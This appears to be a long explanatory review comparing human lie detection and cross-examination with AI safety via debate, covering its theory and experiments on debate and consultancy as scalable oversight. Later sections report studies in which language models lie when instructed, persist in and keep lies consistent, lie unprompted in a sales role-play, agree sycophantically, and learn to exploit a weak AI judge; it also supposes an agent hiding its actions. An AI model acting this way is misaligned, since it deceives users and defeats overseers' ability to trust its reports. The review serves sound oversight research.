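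Very few experiments have tested whether jurors or judges detect lies better after hearing a cross-examination. Researchers have mostly studied witnesses who were trying to be accurate, as Wheatcroft and Ellison did in *Evidence in Court* with 60 people who had watched a crime. In a direct test, some witnesses would lie, others would tell the truth, and a lawyer would cross-examine them all. One group of jurors would see only the original testimony, and another would see the cross-examination too. The difference in d′ between the groups would show how much the cross-examination helped.

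Without such tests, related experiments offer some guidance, but their results are mixed. Holding back evidence makes liars contradict it more often, which should help a lawyer who has evidence the witness doesn't know about. But Levine and McCornack found that people seemed more honest after answering a follow-up question, even when the interviewer had expressed doubt. A liar who gets through cross-examination without contradicting anything might therefore seem more credible than before.

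Jurors could also misread a witness who changes an answer under cross-examination. Suppose half of a group of young children are lying and every liar changes at least one answer. If 85% of the honest children do too, as in the 2003 experiment, only 54% of the children who change an answer are lying. With the 73% found among adults, the figure is 58%. Changing an answer is therefore very weak evidence of lying, even if we assume that cross-examination makes every liar do it.

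### How people discover everyday lies

Most people who discover a lie do so without cross-examining the liar. In the 2002 survey by Park and colleagues, respondents relied mostly on information from other people, physical evidence and confessions, and caught only about 15% of the lies at the time they were told.

The survey left out lies that nobody discovered, so the true rate is probably lower. If the remembered lies were typical of discovered lies, and half of all lies were never discovered, people would catch only 7% or 8% at the time. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review caught a much larger share of lies, but they had to judge whether every statement was true, which people seldom have to do in ordinary conversation.

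People may also remember dramatic discoveries, such as finding a hotel receipt, more readily than a brief suspicion that turned out to be right. But the pattern makes sense given how little a stranger's manner reveals. What other people saw and what the liar left behind can expose a lie, but the listener may learn of this evidence only later. A court can call witnesses and examine records months after the event, whereas an airport agent has to decide within about three minutes, usually from the passenger's answers alone.

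## Why debate is supposed to make lying harder

An AI system may know more about a question than anyone who could check its answer, so a person judging that answer may have no other witness or physical evidence to turn to. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system as the informed critic.

### The debate game

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most useful true information. Developers would train the model on these verdicts, usually with copies of it playing both sides. After training, the model could answer questions without a debate.

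Unlike lawyers, who must argue for their client, the AI debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that training will teach both to tell the truth because telling the truth wins debates. This depends on their central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

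"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists all the advantages of either place. Refuting one of the opponent's claims is enough to win, so a debate can be short even when the full case for an answer would be very long.

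Debate can expose a false claim that the judge could not check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either at least one of the half counts is wrong or the two don't add up to the total. Bob, her opponent, points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after at most 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

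Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumes that the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption about the debaters and worked out how little the judge has to read. If Alice writes out a calculation performed by a circuit with *s* logic gates and Bob points to one faulty gate, the judge needs to read only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

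### Three claims in one

The central claim combines three others: a false story is harder to sustain than a true one, an informed opponent can find its weak point, and the judge can recognise the refutation. If the second and third hold, even an effortless lie should lose, but if either fails, a liar may win however much effort the lie takes.

Most research on human lying is about the effort of telling a false story. People take longer to lie than to tell the truth, at least in short answers, but interviewers have had little success exploiting this by making interviews more tiring.

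The best evidence on whether questioners can find the weak point in a lie comes from interviewers who hold back what they know. They can draw out contradictions, but they typically have only a few facts, such as a fingerprint or a witness statement. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to know roughly as much as the liar. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Having a model debate a copy of itself is meant to prevent this.

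There is some evidence that people recognise a refutation, but they also see refutations where there are none. In the bookshop experiment by Sukumar and colleagues, for example, judges called many honest suspects liars. The judge's task is somewhat different in a debate, where truth bias cannot decide the answer because believing one debater means disbelieving the other. The honest debater can also explain an apparent contradiction.

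Debate also covers honest mistakes, since a good opponent would refute a sincere wrong answer in the same way as a lie.

### A cat, a dog and one pixel

Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate with a game played by people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. One argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything, true or false. Each may reveal only one pixel to the judge, and that pixel is always genuine.

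Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit there is an eye there, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the green and replies that a blade of grass would extend to its top or bottom. Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Alice reveals it, and the judge can see who was right.

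Letting each player reveal one pixel is enough because they rarely need to do it. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

The pixel, like camera footage in a police interview, gives the judge something to check without having to trust either speaker. Irving and colleagues say that without such a fact there is nothing useful to debate, as when two people argue about a coin toss and nobody shows the coin. The example also makes the judge's job unusually easy, since anyone can recognise green. Many disputes about medicine or economics can't be settled by such a simple check.

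### Is a detailed lie hard work for an AI?

OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018) says that the honest player tended to win when people at the company played the game informally, but it doesn't say how many games they played or how often the honest player won. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, "to make it fair to the liar", because constructing a detailed lie is mentally difficult.

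An AI system may not have that disadvantage. A person has to invent details on the spot and remember them while answering the next question. A language model can write a paragraph of invented detail about as fast as a true one, and can reread everything it has said. It could also compare many false stories and choose the one that is hardest to disprove, whereas Bob has to use grass, the first thing he thought of. If human liars lose mainly because they run out of time or memory, their losses are weak evidence about debates between machines.

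But part of Bob's difficulty would remain even if lying took no effort, because the photograph is fixed and his story has to fit every part of it that Alice might mention. Thinking faster helps him only if some false story fits well enough. In the proof about PSPACE, the liar has unlimited computing power and the honest side still wins, so the formal argument for debate doesn't depend on lying being tiring.

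Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment that supports the idea that a liar can be at a disadvantage without being tired. Two computer programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third, which judged what the digit was. One program tried to get the judge to name the correct digit, and the other tried to get it to name any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Honest side wins if the liar need not name a digit | Honest side wins if the liar must name one at the start |
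|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Lying became much harder when the liar had to commit to one false answer, even though it could choose which one, because it could no longer change its story as the game went on. Mental fatigue can't explain the difference, since the debaters were search programs. The judge was also a program, trained to recognise digits from a few pixels, so the result isn't evidence of how people judge arguments.

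### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

In a spoken or written argument, a liar can name an answer at the start and still keep changing what the supporting claims mean. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, which covers debates about physics puzzles that they held at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. The dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them and changed the subject. When new rules made them defend one claim at a time, they exploited ambiguous words.

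In one example from their work, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater could argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". Where the argument fails depends on what "between" means. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, and if it includes 5, the addition counts 5 twice.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Error in the argument |
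|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | It counts 5 twice |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | It says there are two primes, but there is one |

The liar can say that the range includes 5 when the honest debater attacks the count, and that it doesn't when the honest debater attacks the addition. A clever judge would notice the trick here, but ambiguity is harder to expose in a longer argument. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater argued that an iceberg containing an air bubble would displace more water once the air escaped, so the tub would overflow. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could switch between these meanings of "the iceberg", and the honest side had only a few lines to explain the switch.

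Barnes and colleagues solved this with a rule they call cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making a given statement. The copy can't see anything that came later in the debate. The questioner may then show the judge the answer.

In the primes example, the copy has no information about whether the honest debater will attack the count or the addition, so it can't pick the safer meaning. If it consistently says that the range excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count, and if it consistently says that the range includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition. If its answers vary, the judge can see the inconsistency. If it refuses to give any meaning, the claim can't support the argument.

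Developers can easily copy a model by running it again with the later messages removed. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for copying, such as teams of two in which one member leaves the room and later answers questions after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. They had not tested the team version.

A detective who holds back evidence works on the same principle, because the suspect has to commit to an account before learning which details matter. But the detective must think of the right question before revealing the evidence, while the questioner in a debate can discover which detail matters and then go back and ask about it. The detective, however, has evidence such as fingerprints that doesn't depend on what the suspect says. Cross-examination mainly reveals what a debater meant, and someone still has to show that the claim is false.

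Repeated questioning could also make honest debaters look dishonest. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues proposed, a debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest model gave an odd answer 5% of the time, there would be a 40% chance of at least one odd answer in ten. A judge who saw only that answer might take it for a lie, much as investigators can mistake an honest witness's forgetfulness for deceit. Showing the judge all ten answers would make this mistake less likely.

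Barnes and colleagues also worried that, in training, a dishonest model would benefit from giving answers that its own copies could match but its opponent, another copy of the same model, could not predict. They thought the game might have no stable solution. In theory, though, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for anyone to read.

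### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination makes a liar commit to an argument, but the honest debater must then find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this may be impossible even when both debaters know the conclusion is false.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and the problem repeats.

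Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. If the argument is repeatedly split in half, with one guess each time about which half contains the error, the debaters reach a single step after ten guesses. The chance that this step is the faulty one is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and the liar wins. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated.

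Rejecting every long argument that might contain a hidden mistake wouldn't solve the judge's problem, because an honest argument can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it has a flaw somewhere. Whether the flaw is real or invented, one debater defends a complicated argument, the other says that it is wrong without being able to say where, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right.

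Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and is otherwise about as likely to be true as false. The debater then argues both that this claim is true and that it implies the answer. Repeating the process for each part spreads the error through a large argument, and even the debater may not know where it is.

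Barnes once had this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the honest debater, she couldn't find the mistake in an opposing argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure.

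The most serious objection to the theory of debate is that an informed opponent may know a story is false without being able to find the false part. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That could be true if the argument is not too long, or if it would remain correct unless many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

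### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a formal version of debate in which one debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because the first debater must write out every step, she can't hide a flaw in an unstated one.

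There is a proof that the honest side in a debate can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if the liar has an unlimited amount. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the argument is. This gives an exact meaning to the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

Human judgements vary, so in another version of the proof, Alice predicts how people will judge each step. Suppose she is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge asks several people and checks whether the proportion who agree is close to 75%. This version guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise that to about 98%, provided the repeats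 were independent.

The version with varying judgements works efficiently only if small changes in the odds of individual judgements don't greatly change the final answer. Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The largest restriction is that someone must be able to write out the whole argument in steps people can check. For example, a programmer would have to document why every part of a large program works, which gives up much of what made debate attractive. An AI system might also reach a correct answer through pattern recognition that it cannot turn into such an argument.

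### Making the author of the argument find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes who has to find a mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a claim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

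Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw from everyone gains her little. Alice loses this version of the game if she can't show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, whereas in the original Bob would lose if he couldn't find the flaw.

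Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's. The estimator may need much more when an argument has many parts, because the bound on its work grows more than eightfold with each extra part at a given level. They therefore assume that each claim splits into a small, fixed number of parts. An honest prover can also win, but only if she knows the answers to the smaller claims and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not create a large doubt about the conclusion. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the original theorem caused by the definition of stability.

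The stability condition makes the method reject some true arguments. A long mathematical proof in which every step must be right would fail if Bob slightly doubted each step and Alice couldn't remove his doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims to examine. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her, when fewer than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at random. If she says that 50 of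 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and Bob's chance of picking it is one in 50.

Bob's chance of following the error all the way down shrinks with each level of the argument. With a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, he would do so about once in 1,024 debates, and would need about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of doing so at least once. By comparison, if every claim rested on 99 papers or smaller claims, checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion items.

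This method guarantees that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average across questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses people only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how those answers are related. Under that condition, changing the rules of debate cannot remove the difficulty with delicate arguments.

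If Bob can succeed by picking claims at random, the judge might not need Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that lying may not be harder than refuting a lie in a given setting, and that two AI systems may not be equally capable. They designed ways to question a single AI system and spot-check its answers. These work when a conclusion would still hold if a small share of the judgements were wrong, or when the source of the answers has a particular mathematical structure. An opponent is therefore most useful when an argument depends on a few steps and the opponent can tell which one is wrong.

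### What the proofs assume about the judge

None of these proofs shows that people can recognise a refutation. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any small question, and define the correct answer to the large question in terms of the oracle's answers. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed the oracle's answers to vary at random, but left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

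People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and they may fail to follow a dispute about unfamiliar concepts. To address these weaknesses, Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which kinds of question they judge badly. But if most people share a mistaken belief, adding more judges will not correct it, and training debaters on the judges' verdicts would reward the debater who agrees with them.

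## Experiments with debates and with AI systems that lie

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions one expert who must argue for an assigned answer. The judge knows the answer is false half the time, but not whether it is false in a particular case. This makes consultancy the closest match in debate research to a lie-detection interview. The main difference is that a detective usually has some evidence, whereas in consultancy the expert has nearly all of it.

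### People judging current models

In the newest large experiment with human judges, debate helped people somewhat and consultancy did not help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed decisions by 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three turns of up to 100 words.

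Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so even changing answers at random would have raised its score. The percentages correspond to 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, few enough that the two final scores could easily differ this much by chance.

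Other participants read a debate and gave their own verdict before discussing it with a group. With them included, accuracy among about 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. The improvement is modest, but 59% is clearly better than guessing.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. This resembles the probing effect that Levine and McCornack studied in human interviews.

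In the study by Carro and colleagues, the model had more knowledge than the judges and could argue well, but the researchers hid no document from the judges. Earlier experiments created a knowledge gap by giving the experts a text that the judge could not read, and judges did much better in those.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In the first of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), paid writers argued for the right or wrong answer to questions about stories, mostly science fiction, and backed each argument with short quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no clear further benefit.

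*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, which added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judges could not ask questions in either experiment, and because they could search the story themselves, they needed the debaters less.

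In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, take turns as experts and judges. Judges could not see the story, except for short passages that experts chose to show them, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions after every round, in both debate and consultancy, and decided when to stop.

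Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the judges must have believed about 88% of those, which gives

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.12) = 0.253 + 1.175 ≈ 1.43.

This is about seven times the value for people judging strangers' ordinary statements. The judges still had a truth bias, since they believed about 64% of consultants when only half were honest. They were unusually well prepared, having practiced for months and received feedback after every session.

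Michael and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as the expert. Judges caught it 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but believed it only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because they had become too suspicious. Its clumsy lies gave it away, but it had no equally clear way to show when it was being honest. GPT-4 lied poorly in this task, which is weak evidence about how well current models lie.

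In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison with a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. The model generated 16 possible arguments each time and used the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy.

| Experiment with human judges | What the judge lacked | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
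|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Knowledge of the subject | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

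### Whether the judge's questions helped

Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions in every condition, so their experiment cannot show whether the questions helped. Khan and colleagues tested this by having some judges question the debaters after each round while others read a fixed transcript. The two groups were equally accurate, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

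In consultancy, people who asked their own questions did not do significantly better than people who read an interview in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Hartwig's police officers likewise did no better as interrogators than as viewers. These results suggest that a judge gains little from choosing the questions personally. They don't show that questions are useless, because someone asked questions in every interview.

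When AI systems were the judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy in consultancy improved with more rounds of questioning, as dishonest consultants became less persuasive. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three in either consultancy or debate.

The judges' mistakes help explain why questions helped so little. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case a human judge got wrong. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge had been too trusting in only 14%. Michael and colleagues likewise attributed 52% of the errors with human consultants to missing evidence.

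An interviewer who uses evidence strategically withholds some of what they know from the suspect, whereas in consultancy it is the consultant who can withhold information from the judge. The judge has to ask about a contrary passage without knowing that it exists, and a dishonest consultant can answer every question with other passages. If no contrary evidence turns up, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

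In a talk about this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said that a judge facing a single consultant has to ask about many more things to avoid missing something important. Human consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and can quote the missing passage without being asked. Most mistakes in the debates run by Khan and colleagues occurred when the honest debater chose poor quotations.

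Conversation can help more when the AI system is unreliable but has not been told to mislead. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with such an assistant while answering difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the assistant.

### What verified quotations contributed

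A verified quotation, like the single pixel in the cat-and-dog game, gives the judge evidence to rely on. Khan and colleagues tested how much such quotations help AI judges. The judges' accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not use verified quotations, because the dishonest experts could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when the experts could only quote. Letting them add their own words to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

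This fits the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges benefited from quotations but not from arguments. It also fits a survey of 16 of the human judges in the 2024 experiment, 81% of whom said they relied mostly on quotations.

But a dishonest consultant can choose genuine quotations that create a false impression, much as Mary did when she told John a true fact about Valentino's illness. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters together, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Judges can verify that a passage is in the story, but they still need someone who knows the rest of the story to tell them what the passage leaves out.

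Human debates revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story, so the high scores did not come from debaters quoting so much that the judges could work out the answer for themselves. Bowman points out that debaters would eventually quote that much in a very long debate.

Carro and colleagues gave their judges no verified quotations, which might explain why accuracy was so much lower. The judges also had no training, read only short arguments and judged one debate each. Nobody has varied these features separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the missing quotations.

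### Refutation or comparison

Debate lets a judge compare two speakers and lets each speaker answer the other. Comparison alone could explain most of debate's advantage over consultancy, in which the judge hears only one speaker, even though the case for debate relies on the speakers refuting each other.

Suppose a judge heard an honest and a dishonest consultant separately and believed whichever seemed less suspicious. If the judge's suspicion of each follows a bell curve with the same spread, the chance of choosing correctly is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. The consultancies with human experts gave a d′ of about 1.43, so the judge would be right about 84% of the time. Michael and colleagues found the same accuracy in debates. Khan and colleagues found 78% accuracy in consultancy, from which the same calculation predicts at least 86%, close to the 88% they found in debate.

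The rebuttals may still have helped, since judges reached the higher accuracy with less to read. Each debater had half as much space per round as a consultant, and the human debates were 68% as long as the consultancies.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separated the two effects more directly, using an AI judge. In one condition, the judge read arguments from two opposing consultants who could not respond to each other.

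| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Letting the speakers respond to each other added almost nothing on easy questions. On hard ones it added 3.7 percentage points, while simply hearing the other side added 5.3. If people behave similarly, much of debate's advantage comes from giving the judge two accounts to choose between, which an ordinary lie-detection interview does not do.

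### Better liars

A more capable AI system should be better at both lying and exposing lies. Khan and colleagues tested which effect was stronger by making the experts more persuasive. As the experts improved, AI judges became less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill.

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect across a wider range of questions. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, but the advantage of having the right answer did not consistently grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games where a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four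 games as the overseen system grew stronger.

These experiments mostly selected persuasive arguments from models trained for other purposes. Training debaters to win may produce tactics that no prompt would. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters this way in 2026, using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

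### When the judge lacks skill rather than facts

When a judge lacks facts because they have not read a story, one good quotation may be enough to settle the question, but seeing every line of a proof may not help a judge who cannot follow it.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate usually beat both consultancy and the judge answering alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where everyone had the same information, debate still beat consultancy but was little or no better than the judge answering alone.

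Consultancy can therefore be a misleadingly easy baseline for debate to beat. Half of the time, the judge gets a persuasive case for a false answer and nothing on the other side, which can be worse than getting no help. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

Carro and colleagues found mixed effects on the accuracy of newer AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. It also appeared to fall after debate, from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. These judges already answered most questions correctly, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall than that of the human participants.

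Kenton and colleagues also considered experts who argue for the answer they would choose themselves. On the questions without a hidden article, the expert model chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, the AI judges were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. These wrong answers are honest mistakes, so looking for signs of lying would not help judges catch them. In debate, the judges noticed the expert's mistakes much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

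### Models that stand by a false answer

Other researchers have acted more directly as interviewers, getting a model to give a false answer and then questioning it. They first have to decide when a false answer counts as a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts one as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary conditions. This excludes false answers caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, but it does not establish that the model intends anyone to believe the answer, which the traditional definition of lying requires.

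Researchers instructed GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, to lie about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they asked follow-up questions, the model reaffirmed the lie more than 80% of the time without being told to. The figure rose above 90% when their prompts showed it how to reason privately before answering. The model never admitted lying when asked directly whether it had just done so.

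GPT-3.5 was told to lie, like the guilty participants in a mock crime and unlike the students who confessed to cheating. Its refusals to admit lying therefore do not show that a model that lies without being told to would never admit it.

Later models varied widely in how well they kept up a lie. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers told several models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question whenever the first answer was deceptive. The percentages in the table are shares of those first answers.

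| Model | Deceptive first answers | Follow-up also deceptive | Follow-up deceptive and consistent with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 383 | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, told to deceive in the user's message | 244 | 81% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, told to deceive in the system instructions | 309 | 73% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 47% | 28% |
| Gemini | 544 | 7% | 4% |

Even the models that lied most persistently gave a consistent false account only about 70% of the time. Otherwise, they either stopped deceiving or told a lie that was inconsistent with the first. One more question could therefore help a judge detect a lie, but how much it helps depends on how often honest models contradict themselves, which the table doesn't show because it covers only deceptive answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

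### Effort leaves a different trace

People take longer to give short answers when they lie, but *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) suggests that language models put less work into some false answers. The researchers gave models a puzzle about a chain of connections with one link missing, then asked a simpler question about the same link. In one example, Qwen3-235B made up the link in its first answer, then correctly identified it as missing in its second.

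When models contradicted themselves in this way, they had written much less reasoning for the hard question than for the easier one. The researchers suggest that the models were looking for a shortcut. If so, the false answer came from too little work, and making the task harder would produce more false answers rather than expose them. But the false answer could also be an ordinary mistake, made in a short, careless attempt at a hard puzzle. The contradiction shows that the first answer was wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew this at the time.

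Of the techniques used on people, asking about facts that constrain the story is the most likely to work on AI systems, because it does not depend on how much effort lying takes. For example, if an AI agent has hidden something it did, an investigator might first ask it for an account and then compare that account with the computer's logs. The experiments described here tested false answers rather than hidden actions, so they cannot show how well this would work.

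### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried a method with no obvious human counterpart. After a suspected lie, they asked the model up to 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. Some were about lying in general, some were about simple facts, and some made no sense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" They asked each question separately, from the same point in the conversation. They then used a formula fitted to 1,792 examples to estimate from the answers whether the model had lied.

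The researchers scored the formula by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 50%, and people judging strangers' ordinary statements score about 56%. The formula scored close to 100% on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, even on new topics, and above 90% for most of the models that the researchers had trained to lie.

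The method worked less well when lying served a purpose. In role-plays, GPT-3.5 played characters such as a salesperson with a quota to meet who was selling a breed of dog prone to illness. It sometimes lied without being told to, and the method scored 76% on those lies. When a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the score was only 42%, worse than guessing. That score rose to 74% when the formula used the probabilities behind the model's answers instead of the answers themselves, but an outsider may not have access to those probabilities.

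The scores were high partly because a model told to lie once often goes on lying. The formula's estimates correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie again, so the formula was partly detecting a general tendency to give false answers. A salesperson who lies only about the dogs has no reason to lie about the location of Venezuela. In the role-plays, questions about simple facts were of little use, scoring 53%.

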